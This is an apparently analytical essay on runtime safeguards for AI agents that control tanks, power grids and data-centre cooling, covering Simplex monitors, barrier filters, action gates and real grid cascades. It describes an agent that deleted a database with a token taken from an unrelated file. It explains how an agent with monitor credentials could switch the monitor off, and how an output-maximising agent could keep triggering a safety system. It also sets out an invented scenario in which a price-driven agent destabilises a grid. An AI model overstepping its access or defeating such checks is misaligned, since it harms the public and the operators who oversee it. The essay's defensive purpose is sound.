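The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It pairs a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can prove safe with a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers can verify. A monitor leaves the complex controller in charge until the system nears a state from which the simple controller could no longer recover, then switches to the simple one. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, describes the result as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

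*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. A fast, unverified program sorts the list, and a small checker goes through the result once to confirm that it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. The fast program can rearrange items but can't add, change or delete any. The final list is then always correct, even if a person replaces the fast program.

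Commands to physical equipment are harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex avoids this problem by having its monitor reject only the commands that might lead to a state the simple controller cannot stabilise. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is new and complex, while its secondary software follows the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should always fly within the range of conditions that the secondary software can handle.

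The backup can be much simpler than the controller it replaces. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), which applies Simplex to controllers that learn, points out that the backup need not do the same job as the main controller. If an agent schedules a power station to earn the most money, its backup might only hold the output steady until a person takes over.

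Runtime assurance has already saved a pilot's life when human warnings did not work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor radioed him three times. At about the third call, an automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled it level and pulled it up. The main controller was a human, but the system would have worked the same way with an AI.

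This independence is a large practical advantage with language models, which suppliers replace every few months. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the safeguard again when the main controller changes, and that verifying it gets no harder as that controller grows more complex. They also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the controller itself.

Sha requires that faults in the complex software be unable to corrupt the simple part, that the simple part run in time, and that it work correctly despite those faults. For an AI agent, the first requirement includes keeping the simple part's login details out of the agent's reach. The PocketOS agent deleted a database using a token from an unrelated file, and an agent that can find the login for its monitor may be able to switch the monitor off.

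### When the monitor has to act

Suppose an AI agent fills a 10 m³ tank through a valve that lets in 0.05 m³ per second when fully open. The simple controller can only close the valve. The monitor takes 2 seconds to detect that the level has passed a threshold, and the valve then takes 10 seconds to close at a constant rate.

During the 2 seconds of detection, 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 m³ enters. While the valve closes, the flow averages half its full value, which adds 0.05 × 10 / 2 = 0.25 m³. In total 0.35 m³ still enters, so the threshold can be no higher than 9.65 m³. In general, for a tank of volume *V*(max) and an inflow *q*,

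*V*(switch) = *V*(max) − *q* × (*t*(detect) + *t*(close)/2)

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between states that break no rule and the smaller set of safe states, from which the system can still avoid breaking one. For example, a 10 m³ tank that holds 9.8 m³ with its valve fully open has not yet overflowed, but it is not in a safe state. Even if the valve started to close at once, another 0.25 m³ would enter, and the tank would overflow by 0.05 m³.

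The threshold depends on everything the agent can do. If the agent can also open a second, identical inlet, 0.70 m³ enters after the level passes the threshold, and a threshold of 9.65 m³ lets the tank overflow by 0.35 m³. The engineer who sets the threshold therefore has to assume the largest inflow the equipment permits, even if the agent has never used it. The threshold also depends on the condition of the equipment. An old valve that takes 20 seconds to close lets in 0.60 m³, so a guarantee based on the 10-second valve no longer holds.

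The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back to the agent. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends keeping the simple controller in charge for a minimum time, because switching back and forth can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. An agent that regained control of the tank immediately would probably open the valve again.

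### Slowing down before the limit

Closing the valve at 9.65 m³ is abrupt. A control barrier function allows a gentler limit, which tightens as the tank fills.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem from the 1940s. Roughly, a system that starts within a set of states stays there if it never moves outwards at the edge. For the tank, this means that the inflow must be zero at the moment the tank is full, which is little help with a valve that takes 10 seconds to close. The newer condition applies at every level. If *h* is the remaining room in the tank, it requires that

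d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. (The general theory also allows other increasing functions of *h*; *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) is a recent paper that uses this linear form.) With no outflow, the room shrinks at the rate of the inflow *q*, so the condition becomes

*q* ≤ *α* × (10 − *V*)

The permitted inflow is *α* times the remaining room. With *α* = 0.1 per second, the limits are as follows:

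| Level (m³) | Remaining room (m³) | Permitted inflow (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.10, more than the valve can supply |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.05, the valve's full flow |
| 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 0 |

While the tank holds less than 9.5 m³, the filter passes the agent's commands unchanged. Above that level, it replaces any command for too much flow with the nearest permitted one. If the agent keeps requesting full flow, the unfilled space shrinks from 0.5 m³ to 0.18 m³ after 10 seconds and 0.02 m³ after 30 seconds, but the tank never completely fills.

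A higher *α* lets the agent run at full flow for longer but then requires a faster cut. At 0.1 per second, the inflow has to fall by up to 0.005 m³/s each second, which is the fastest the valve can close. With a higher value, the valve could not close fast enough and the guarantee would fail. At 0.01 per second, the filter would start to restrict the flow when the tank was only half full. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar choice between a permissive filter and one that intervenes early.

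The condition also applies to a system that has already left its safe set, for example because of a measurement error. Ames and colleagues show that meeting the condition then drives the system back. At 10.1 m³ the formula gives an inflow of −0.01 m³/s, so the tank has to drain. If the tank has no drain, no controller can satisfy the formula.

Barrier filters have practical drawbacks too. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions chattering, in which the filter's commands jump rapidly back and forth. The paper describes Simplex as the better choice for computers with little processing power, but notes that the switching rules that need the least computation are only as reliable as the mathematical certificates they are based on.

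### Safety systems with their own sensors

All these calculations assume that the monitor has the correct level. If the monitor uses the agent's gauge and that gauge sticks at 9.2 m³, both will treat the tank as safe while it overflows. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the general point that duplicating computers does not protect against faults the duplicates share, including design faults.

Refineries and chemical plants deal with this through safety instrumented systems, which are covered by the international standard IEC 61511. Such a system has its own sensors, logic unit and valves, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. In the tank, the agent could use the ordinary gauge and valve, which would belong to the control system. A separate level switch at or below 9.65 m³ would signal separate logic to close a second valve. If air pressure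 holds that valve open against a spring, the valve also closes when the power or the air supply fails.

The agent cannot override this system with any command to the ordinary valve. It could still defeat the system if somebody gave it access to the safety logic, for instance to adjust alarm settings.

According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian rules go further and require nuclear power plants to keep safety systems completely separate from control systems, and other countries have similar rules. The argument is that avoiding complexity is better than trying to master it. A safety system that shares nothing with the control system can stay small enough for people to check thoroughly, however complicated the control system becomes.

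IEC 61511 also requires a rating for each safety function, based on how likely it is to fail on demand, meaning when the process reaches the limit and the function has to act. A level 1 function fails between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and a level 3 function between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000.

### How often the safeguard has to work

A failure probability per demand gives no accident rate until somebody multiplies it by the number of demands:

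accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure per demand

If a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, a plant that needs it once a year will have an accident about once in 1,000 years. If the plant needs the same safeguard 100 times a year, it will have an accident every ten years, and the chance of at least one accident over 20 years rises from 2% to 86%.

An optimising controller could cause this increase with a small change. Suppose a plant fills the tank 4,000 times a year, and the highest level in each filling is normally distributed around a target, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m³. With a target of 9.30 m³, the level reaches 9.65 m³ about once a year. An agent told to raise output moves the target to 9.45 m³. Each filling now delivers 1.6% more, and the safeguard has to act about 91 times a year.

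This looks worthwhile to the agent because each time the safeguard closes the valve, the plant loses only a few minutes of production and nothing spills. Until the safeguard fails, the agent's records of reaching the limit will therefore contain only these small losses.

The standard accounts for how often a safety function has to act. It rates functions that have to act no more than once a year by their probability of dangerous failure per demand, and those that have to act more often by their dangerous failures per hour. But a company can add an agent to an existing plant without changing the safety system, and may conclude that the old rating still applies.

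The multiplication can also exaggerate the danger, because it treats each demand as an independent chance of failure. A valve that has jammed unnoticed stays jammed until a test or a demand reveals it. If the plant tests the valve once a year, such a fault stays hidden for six months on average, so an average failure probability of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to one fault in 500 years. Each fault can cause at most one accident of this kind. Going from one demand a year to a hundred would therefore only about double the accident rate, from once in 1,000 years to once in 500.

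The full factor of 100 applies to failures that depend on the circumstances of each demand, such as a level that rises faster than the designer assumed. An agent changes these circumstances as well as the number of demands. If the most profitable way to run the plant is also one in which the safeguard works poorly, the agent will return to it repeatedly. The failure rate that engineers calculated for other conditions would then be too low.

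A plant can keep demands on the safety system rare by giving the agent a stricter limit than the safety system's. If a barrier filter held the agent to 9.6 m³, the safety system would normally have to act only when the filter failed. The owner would also have to count the demands and suspend the agent if there were more than one or two a year.

### Gates for language-model agents

A language-model agent usually gives its commands one at a time through software tools, so a safeguard can check each one before it takes effect. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes such a safeguard for a power grid. The agent has no credentials for the equipment and can only propose one of four kinds of action: changing a generator's output, opening a line, cutting off some customers, or doing nothing. The safeguard applies the proposed action to a model of the grid and calculates the resulting power flows.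 It releases the command only if the grid stays connected, lines and generators stay within their limits, and the cut in supply does not exceed a set maximum. Otherwise, it blocks the command and sends a person or a separately certified controller a list of the limits the action would have broken.

Rafy tested the TwinGridShield gate on a simulated grid with 14 nodes. A random generator stood in for a manipulated language model and made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. A check of each command's format stopped none of them, and a filter for suspicious text let 210 through. The gate let none through, and 95% of its decisions took less than half a millisecond.

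That zero says little about safety on a real grid, as Rafy acknowledges, because the same model decided which actions were unsafe and which ones to block. In a more informative test, the gate's model differed from the simulated grid:

| Size of the error | Unsafe actions approved when each load was wrong by up to this much | Unsafe actions approved when real line ratings were this much lower than in the model |
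|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in the loads partly cancel out, but a hot, windless day could reduce how much every line can carry. The gate could use lower ratings as a precaution, but it would then block more safe actions.

TwinGridShield evaluates one action at a time and does not cover voltage limits, rapid swings in the grid, outdated information about which lines are in service, or cascades. Like Grid-Agent's checks, it would have approved switching off the direct line to the city, so a gate for live operation would also need an N-1 check.

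Xia addresses the stuck gauge problem. Gates like TwinGridShield assess an action using the same measurements and network records that the agent used to choose it. If these are wrong, the same error can lead the agent to propose an unsafe action and the gate to approve it, so the gate's approval provides no additional evidence that the action is safe.

Xia tested this on a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. The gate received 1,654 requests to let some of them produce more power, and had to determine whether each would push the voltage over its limit. All were close calls. The ordinary gate calculated the outcome with a detailed model and applied standard tests for bad data. An improved gate also read the electricity meters of up to four customers where the model predicted the largest voltage rises. It added the predicted rise to these readings, then tried a quarter or half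 of the requested change to see whether the grid responded as expected.

| Source of error | Unsafe requests approved, ordinary gate | Unsafe requests approved, improved gate |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified data from the solar installations | 95% | 3% |
| Records place an installation on the wrong one of three conductors | 42% | 12% |
| A line's impedance is 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 10% |
| An installation's voltage control is off but the records show it on | 12% | 3% |

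The last three rows matter most for accidents because ordinary record-keeping mistakes can cause them. In the second row, the extra meters help less because their positions come from the same faulty records. The improved gate still approved 20% of the unsafe requests when Xia tailored the falsified data to it.

With correct data, however, the new gate rejected 22% of the safe requests, while the ordinary one rejected 3%. Simply adding a 1% safety margin worked much worse, rejecting every safe request and letting through 22% of the unsafe ones when the data were false. Getting meter readings on demand takes minutes, so the method suits planned changes but would be useless in the last seconds of a cascade.

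Three Claude models did rather well in the same study. They had access to the meters but no gate to stop them, and they consulted the meters in at least 89% of cases. None caused a violation when the only interference was falsified data, but a misleading note in the data led two of them to approve three unsafe requests in total. When Xia offered two of the models the improved gate as an optional tool, they used it nearly every time, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Almost all the remaining violations were unsafe requests that the gate had approved. An enforced gate therefore helps most when an agent might skip the check, and the quality of the gate's evidence matters either way. The tests covered one local grid and one family of models.

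### Google's cooling controller

The best-documented commercial AI controller with such safeguards cools data centres. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for fans, pumps and other cooling equipment. Operators liked the results but found the recommendations took too much work to carry out. By August 2018, Google had let the AI apply its settings directly. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the system was managing the cooling at several data centres by itself.

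*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the AI received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect future energy use. It discarded actions in which it had little confidence and chose the best remaining one within a set of safety limits. The AI ran in the cloud and sent its instructions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits.

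Google's safeguards for its AI cooling controller resemble Simplex. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system automatically moved to a neutral state. Operators could switch off the AI at any time, and conventional rules would take over smoothly. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range of conditions than the equipment allowed, which gave up some of the possible savings. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months.

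These figures come from the company that built the system. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the local check rejected an instruction, which would show how often the AI's instructions fell outside its limits. They also planned to widen the range as the technology matured, which could place more demands on the local check.

There is little public information about the system's current state. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes it in the present tense, as processing thousands of measurements every minute and adapting continuously. But the 40% saving the magazine cites is the figure MIT Technology Review reported for the older system, which only made recommendations, so the article is weak evidence of how much the AI controls today.

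Cooling is also fairly forgiving, because a large building usually warms slowly enough for a five-minute cycle, and conventional rules can run the equipment safely, if less efficiently. The design shows that an AI can control industrial equipment within an envelope. The same envelope might not be enough for a grid, where the effects of a wrong action can spread in seconds.

### Safe devices in an unsafe system

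The main objection to safety envelopes is that an envelope around each device does not make the whole system safe. The overvoltage relays in Spain protected individual plants by disconnecting them, but those disconnections helped bring down two national grids.

The same thing can happen with the tank. Suppose a pump supplies three identical tanks with a steady 0.15 m³ per second, or 0.05 m³ per second to each. Each tank has its own monitor, which starts to close that tank's valve at 9.65 m³. An inspector who tests the tanks one at a time finds that none can overflow.

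Tank A fills first and its valve closes. The pump keeps running, so B and C receive 0.075 m³ per second each. When B reaches 9.65 m³, another 0.075 × 7 = 0.525 m³ enters before its valve closes, and the tank overflows by 0.175 m³. Tank C then receives the full 0.15 m³ per second and overflows by 0.70 m³. By the end, the pump is pushing against three closed valves. Each monitor acted at the right level for an inflow of 0.05 m³ per second, but the earlier valve closures had increased the inflow to B and C.

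One remedy is to design every tank for the worst effect its neighbours can have on it. Each monitor would then have to act at 10 − 0.15 × 7 = 8.95 m³, which reduces every tank's usable space by 0.7 m³. Another remedy is an interlock for the whole system that slows or stops the pump when any valve closes. This wastes less space, but the interlock must be connected to all three tanks and designed for them together.

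Designers of a gate for grid agents face the same choice. In the three-line corridor, one agent switched off a line for maintenance while another bought more power from far away. Two separate gates would have approved both moves if they had no N-1 check and each used data from before the other agent's action. A single gate for both agents could have stopped the second move if it handled one request at a time and updated its model after each.

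Such a gate becomes harder to build as the system grows. Hobbs and colleagues note that methods for calculating safe sets in advance generally do not scale to complex systems with many variables, and can produce sets much smaller than necessary. An engineer can work out the safe levels for three tanks on paper, but nobody can do the same for every voltage and relay on a national grid. Simulating each proposed action is more practical, though it takes time and depends on an accurate model.

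Al-Refai and colleagues conclude that developers must test the links between agents as well as each agent alone, so that local errors do not grow into system-wide failures. They also found little integration of formal verification and runtime monitoring in the four fields they surveyed. A safety envelope for a whole grid would also have to cover the protection settings of private power stations.

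## The Virginia data-centre load loss of July 2024, and a scenario built on it

Private protection settings can disconnect demand as well as generation from a grid. On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia that had been drawing about 1,500 MW switched to their own backup power during 82 seconds of faults on a single line. The main account is *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from NERC, North America's grid reliability organisation. It attributes the whole loss to the customers' own protection and controls. That equipment followed fixed rules, and the review mentions no AI agent.

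### Three dips in a minute

At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line and left a permanent short circuit. Relays correctly switched the line off within a few hundredths of a second. Many faults on overhead lines clear by themselves, so the line's controls tried to switch it back on. They tried three times from each end, and only the first attempts from the two ends happened at the same time. Each attempt reconnected the short circuit to the grid, and the voltage in the area dipped to 25–40% of normal.

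| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration (milliseconds) | Dips within the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

Data centres protect their computers with uninterruptible power supplies, which take over the moment the grid voltage dips. Battery systems usually reconnect to the grid automatically once the voltage recovers. Other systems use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff typically have to reconnect those by hand.

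Most of the lasting loss came from another rule, which counts dips. Typically, after three dips in one minute, the data centre moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it manually. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW left the grid and did not return for hours.

The last column of the table shows how much depended on timing. If the line's controls had waited another 45 seconds before the second round of attempts and kept the later intervals, a one-minute counter would never have gone above two. The data centres' owners had no particular reason to know the line's reconnection schedule, nor did the line's engineers to know about the counters. NERC now advises grid operators to consider such customers when they set up automatic reconnection.

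Each data centre had a good reason for its rule. Shalin Savalia, an AWS engineer who designs data-centre power systems, points out in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that switching to batteries costs an owner almost nothing, while losing power to the computers is very expensive. He thinks the industry then copied the same designs from campus to campus, so the equipment now disconnects at the same time. He wants the industry to help write the new rules, but his account of the mechanism agrees with NERC's.

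The grid handled the loss of 1,500 MW of load easily, and nobody outside the data centres lost supply as a result. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7% above nominal because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power, and operators switched off capacitors to bring it down.

### A larger repeat in 2026

A more worrying event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in northern Virginia out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage so much that data centres drawing another 1,099 MW disconnected. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW, which is somewhat less than the two waves combined and was nearly 4% of its demand at the time.

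The second wave makes this a cascade, which spread through the same mechanism as in Spain. Each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of another 0.37 MW, well below the value of 1 at which the branching measure λ predicts unlimited spread. The cascade stopped, and PJM brought the imbalance between generation and demand back within its limit in nine minutes. But λ depends on how much equipment is close to its trip setting, so the figure from this one event is a poor guide to what would happen on a hotter day or with a larger cluster of data centres.

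### What NERC has required since

NERC first issued recommendations in a Level 2 alert in September 2025. The alert set out practices for connecting and operating large loads because planning studies had not predicted the losses, as NERC (2026) later explained. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, the replies showed that grid operators' models could not predict how 77% of some 33,000 MW of data-centre load would behave in a disturbance.

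The Level 3 alert of 4 May 2026 is in NERC's highest category. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "Essential Actions" for grid planners and operators. They should collect each data centre's protection settings, its maximum ramp rate (how fast its demand can rise or fall) and the conditions under which it reconnects. They should also study the simultaneous loss of several centres, install fault recorders and set up direct communication with the data-centre customers. The planners and operators had to acknowledge the alert and report their progress by 3 August, but they did not have to carry out the actions, and the alert carries no penalties. It also did not bind the data centres, which were not subject to NERC's standards.

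On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for these loads by the end of the year. In *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, Walton (2026) reports that a first set passed its final industry ballot in October. These standards would apply to computing loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. In *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, Patel (2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

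The first phase leaves out the rule that matters most here, a ride-through requirement, which obliges a customer to stay connected during a brief voltage dip. PJM expected NERC to add one only in 2027, so PJM (2026) proposed its own on 16 November. In Texas, ride-through rules had already taken effect on 1 August.

### The 50.2 hertz problem

Germany found a similar weakness before it caused a blackout. Until 2011, its rules required small generators on local grids, including rooftop solar systems, to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. High frequency means too much generation, so a single system disconnecting is harmless and even slightly helpful. But hundreds of thousands of systems shared the same threshold. On a sunny day, they could have disconnected together and turned a small surplus into a very large shortage within about a second.

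*Grid-related ancillary services*, from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), estimates that solar systems producing about 9,000 MW could have switched off together. The reserves of the whole European grid covered 3,000 MW. ENTSO-E's *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012) counted 14,000 MW of German solar capacity with this setting.

The frequency rarely gets that high, but it did in November 2006, when the continental grid broke into three parts. In the part with too much power, wind farms disconnected and reconnected uncontrollably around 50.2 hertz, and some areas came close to collapse. ENTSO-E concluded that with the solar capacity of 2012, the same event would have ended in a total blackout.

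Changing the setting was slow and expensive because technicians had to visit most sites. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from FNN, the German forum for network technology, estimated that changing about 315,000 systems would take three years and cost €65–175 million. It proposed that some systems reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. The rest, which could only switch on or off, would get different thresholds, spread at random by type of inverter (the device that converts a solar panel's output to alternating current). Technicians had converted about 200,000 installations by August 2014, according to pv magazine (2014). Clean Energy Wire reports that a gradual response has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018.

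The ministry also says that wind, biomass and other small plants totalling 27,000 MW would have disconnected if the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, just when the grid needed their power. Germany ordered another retrofit for about 21,000 of these plants.

### How fast the frequency falls

A sudden shortage slows every generator on the grid, because the spinning machines give up some of their energy to cover it. The inertia constant *H* measures that store. It is the number of seconds for which the machines could supply their full rated power from their motion alone. If their combined rating is *S*, they hold energy *H* × *S*. This energy varies with the square of the speed, and it follows that a shortage Δ*P* makes the frequency fall at an initial rate of

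Δ*P* × *f*₀ / (2 × *H* × *S*)

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency. Take a fairly small grid with connected machines rated at 30 gigavolt-amperes (GVA), the unit for the combined rating of generators, and with *H* = 4 seconds and *f*₀ = 50 hertz. A shortage of 2 GW gives

2 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 30) ≈ 0.42 hertz per second

If nothing else responded, the frequency would fall to 49 hertz in about 2.4 seconds. On a grid ten times as large, the same fall would take about 24 seconds.

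The formula treats the grid as a single rotating mass. Maslo and Kasembe (2018), in *Mitigation Measures for Photovoltaics Retrofit*, used a model of this kind to study the effects of inertia and load on the 50.2 hertz problem. They also used a model with many nodes. A single-mass model cannot represent local voltage, which matters in the scenario below.

### A constructed scenario: one price, two thousand sites

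In this invented case, a company pools batteries and flexible equipment, such as cold stores and car chargers, across 2,000 sites. It puts an AI agent in control of them, with the goal of buying electricity as cheaply as possible. The batteries can charge or discharge at 700 MW in total, and the flexible equipment can draw another 600 MW.

Early one evening the price is €90 per megawatt-hour. The batteries are discharging at full power and the flexible equipment is off. Then the agent's price feed changes to −€90. The minus sign may be a data error, or the price may really have turned negative. In either case the agent orders everything on, because at −€90 the company would earn money by consuming power.

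The batteries switch from supplying 700 MW to drawing 700 MW, which adds 1,400 MW to demand on the grid. The flexible equipment adds another 600 MW, so demand rises by 2,000 MW, although the company owns only 1,300 MW of equipment.

| Stage | Access the agent needs | Coupling that carries the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent takes over the sites | Write access to every site's power setting | One program decides for all sites |
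| 2. The price reading turns negative | Read access to a price feed | Every site's plan depends on the same number |
| 3. The agent orders all sites to consume | Permission to act alone, with no limit on the total change | The sites obey within a second |
| 4. The frequency falls | None | All generators and customers share one frequency |
| 5. Other companies' generators disconnect | None | Many relays have the same low-frequency setting |
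| 6. The grid sheds customers or collapses | None | Load shedding has to outrun the loss of generation |

The agent needs access for only three stages. It never operates a breaker or a power station, and each order it sends would be normal at a single site. A simple script with a price threshold could do the same. An agent adds risk mainly if its owner trusts it with more sites than they would trust to a script, or if it works out on its own that moving everything at once earns the most.

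### Reserves, ramp limits and caps

Reserves would stop the scenario on the continental European grid. ENTSO-E's records show that losing a direct-current link carrying 2,000 MW moves the frequency by about 0.135 hertz. The agent's order would therefore lower the frequency from 50 to about 49.87 hertz, and most people would never hear of it. By proportion, a shift of 3,000 MW would move the frequency by 0.2 hertz, roughly where the reserves run out.

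But the frequency might already be below 50 hertz when the agent acts. Power stations change their output in large blocks when trading periods begin and end, and ENTSO-E reports that this regularly pushes the frequency more than 0.1 hertz from normal in the mornings and evenings. An agent that trades on price is likely to act at these times. If the frequency were already at 49.9 hertz, the agent's order would take it to about 49.77, which is below the 49.8 hertz at which some small generators were set to disconnect in 2012.

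In the 30 GVA grid, the outcome depends on how fast reserves arrive. If they rise steadily from zero to 2 GW over *T* seconds, the average shortage in that time is 1 GW, and the frequency falls by about 0.42 × *T*/2 hertz. Reserves that take 2 seconds limit the fall to about 0.42 hertz. To keep the frequency above 49 hertz, the reserves must arrive in full within 4.8 seconds. Batteries can respond this quickly, but many power stations cannot. Control-room operators, who needed many minutes in Ohio in 2003, would be too slow to help.

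A ramp limit changes these numbers a great deal for little money. Suppose every site has to spread a change over five minutes. Demand then grows by 6.7 MW per second. If the shortage grows at a steady rate *r*, the frequency falls by

*r* × *f*₀ × *t*² / (4 × *H* × *S*)

after *t* seconds. With no other response it now takes 38 seconds to reach 49 hertz instead of 2.4, so slower reserves have time to start. The company loses a few minutes at the better price. NERC recommends agreed ramp rates for data centres that reconnect, for the same reason. If an agent brought 1,260 MW of them back at one moment because the outage had ended, it would create a sudden shortage of its own. The ramp limit has to sit in the site's own controller, out of the agent's reach.

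Grid operators could also cap how much demand one company may move within a minute. A 500 MW cap would reduce the initial rate of frequency change to 0.10 hertz per second. The cap would have to apply to the change in demand rather than the capacity of the equipment, because a battery that switches between charging and discharging at full power changes demand by twice its rated power. The cap would also fail if several companies' agents reacted to the same price, since four companies moving 500 MW each would again move 2,000 MW. A cap on each owner would not have reduced the danger from Germany's solar systems, which had hundreds of thousands of owners.

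### Site rules that differ

A better defence against a shared cause may be to adapt the German repair. Each site could measure the frequency itself and block any increase in its consumption when the frequency is low, even if the agent has ordered one. If the frequency fell at 0.42 hertz per second, it would pass 49.8 hertz after about half a second, and the sites would begin to cancel the order long before load shedding started.

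But if every site stops at exactly 49.8 hertz, the company recreates the 50.2 hertz problem. All the demand vanishes at once, the frequency jumps back, and all the sites start again, much as the wind farms did in 2006. A gradual rule, which works like the barrier filter on the tank, avoids this. Each site could withdraw more of its change as the frequency falls from 49.8 hertz, until none of the change remains at 49.4. If the sites react quickly enough, the agent's order alone cannot push the frequency below 49.4 hertz.

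Random delays are a cheaper alternative for equipment that can only switch on or off. If each cold store waits a random time of up to five minutes before it obeys, the total rises about as slowly as it would under the ramp limit. ENTSO-E expected natural variation in measurements and trip delays to prevent solar systems from all disconnecting at once while the frequency changed slowly. Differences between sites are therefore worth keeping, although a company with an agent in charge will be tempted to remove them because uniform sites are easier to manage.

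### What a regional blackout would require

The order could black out a region through frequency alone only if three conditions were met at once. The shift would have to exceed the reserves, which means well over 3,000 MW on the continental grid, or perhaps 2,000 MW on a small grid or in a region already cut off from neighbouring grids, as Italy was in 2003. The sites would have to respond within seconds, with no ramp limit or frequency rule of their own. Automatic load shedding would also have to fail or shed too little.

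That last condition is hard to meet. In 2006, grid frequency in the part of Europe that was short of power fell to about 49 hertz, and automatic schemes cut 18,955 MW of demand, which kept the rest running. Automatic cuts would probably keep most of the 30 GVA grid running too, with about 2 GW of customers losing power for an hour or two.

The outcome could be worse if generators disconnected before load shedding began. If wind and solar plants supplying another 2 GW disconnected at 49.5 hertz, which the frequency would reach 1.2 seconds after the agent's order, the shortage would double and the frequency would fall twice as fast. Without load shedding, it would reach 47.5 hertz, the level at which the last Italian generators disconnected, 3.6 seconds after the order. Load shedding would have to remove 4 GW in the 1.8 seconds between 49 and 47.5 hertz.

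The real events in Virginia are only partial evidence against the scenario. The eastern American grid lost 3,800 MW of demand in July 2026, almost twice the amount the agent shifts, and kept running. However, generators can usually reduce their output after a loss of demand, whereas a sudden rise in demand requires spare capacity that is already online.

A voltage problem is a more realistic cause of a blackout than a frequency problem. The whole grid helps to control frequency, but voltage depends on nearby equipment. Suppose the company's sites are all around one city and the price jumps up instead of down. The agent switches off the flexible equipment and discharges the batteries, which reduces the load on the lines and raises the voltage. Data centres and power plants with sensitive relays then disconnect, as the second wave did in Virginia. Spain's grid collapsed after losing about 2,500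 MW of generation, although European reserves could have covered a larger loss.

This version needs a region with little equipment that controls voltage quickly, many relays set close to the normal range, and a fleet concentrated there. None of these is unusual by itself. Checking the company's total megawatts would not reveal the danger, because the same 2,000 MW spread over a continent would be harmless. In most regions the voltage would rise by a few percent, some data centres would run on diesel for the evening, and operators would switch off capacitors until the voltage came down.

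## Texas 2021 and the Aurora test: damage that outlasts the fault

How long a blackout lasts depends largely on the state of the power stations after the collapse. If they are intact and have fuel, operators can restart a national grid within a day, as they did in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Without fuel, a restart could take weeks. If large machines have broken, parts of the grid may be without power for months or years until replacements arrive.

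In February 2021, the Texas power grid came within minutes of a collapse whose damage would probably have outlasted the fault that caused it. No AI agent was involved. FERC and NERC's joint report, *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), attributes the emergency to frozen equipment and a shortage of natural gas.

### Four minutes and 23 seconds

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). Only direct-current links with a total capacity of about 1,220 MW connect it to its neighbours. Demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February, as arctic air moved south. After midnight, power stations began to fail faster than ERCOT could make up for the lost power.

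| Time on 15 February | Event | Frequency (hertz) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | ERCOT orders a first cut of 1,000 MW in demand | 59.944 |
| 1:26 | Frequency recovers | 60.001 |
| 1:45 | ERCOT orders another 1,000 MW as more generators fail | 59.820 |
| 1:50 | It orders another 3,000 MW | 59.496 |
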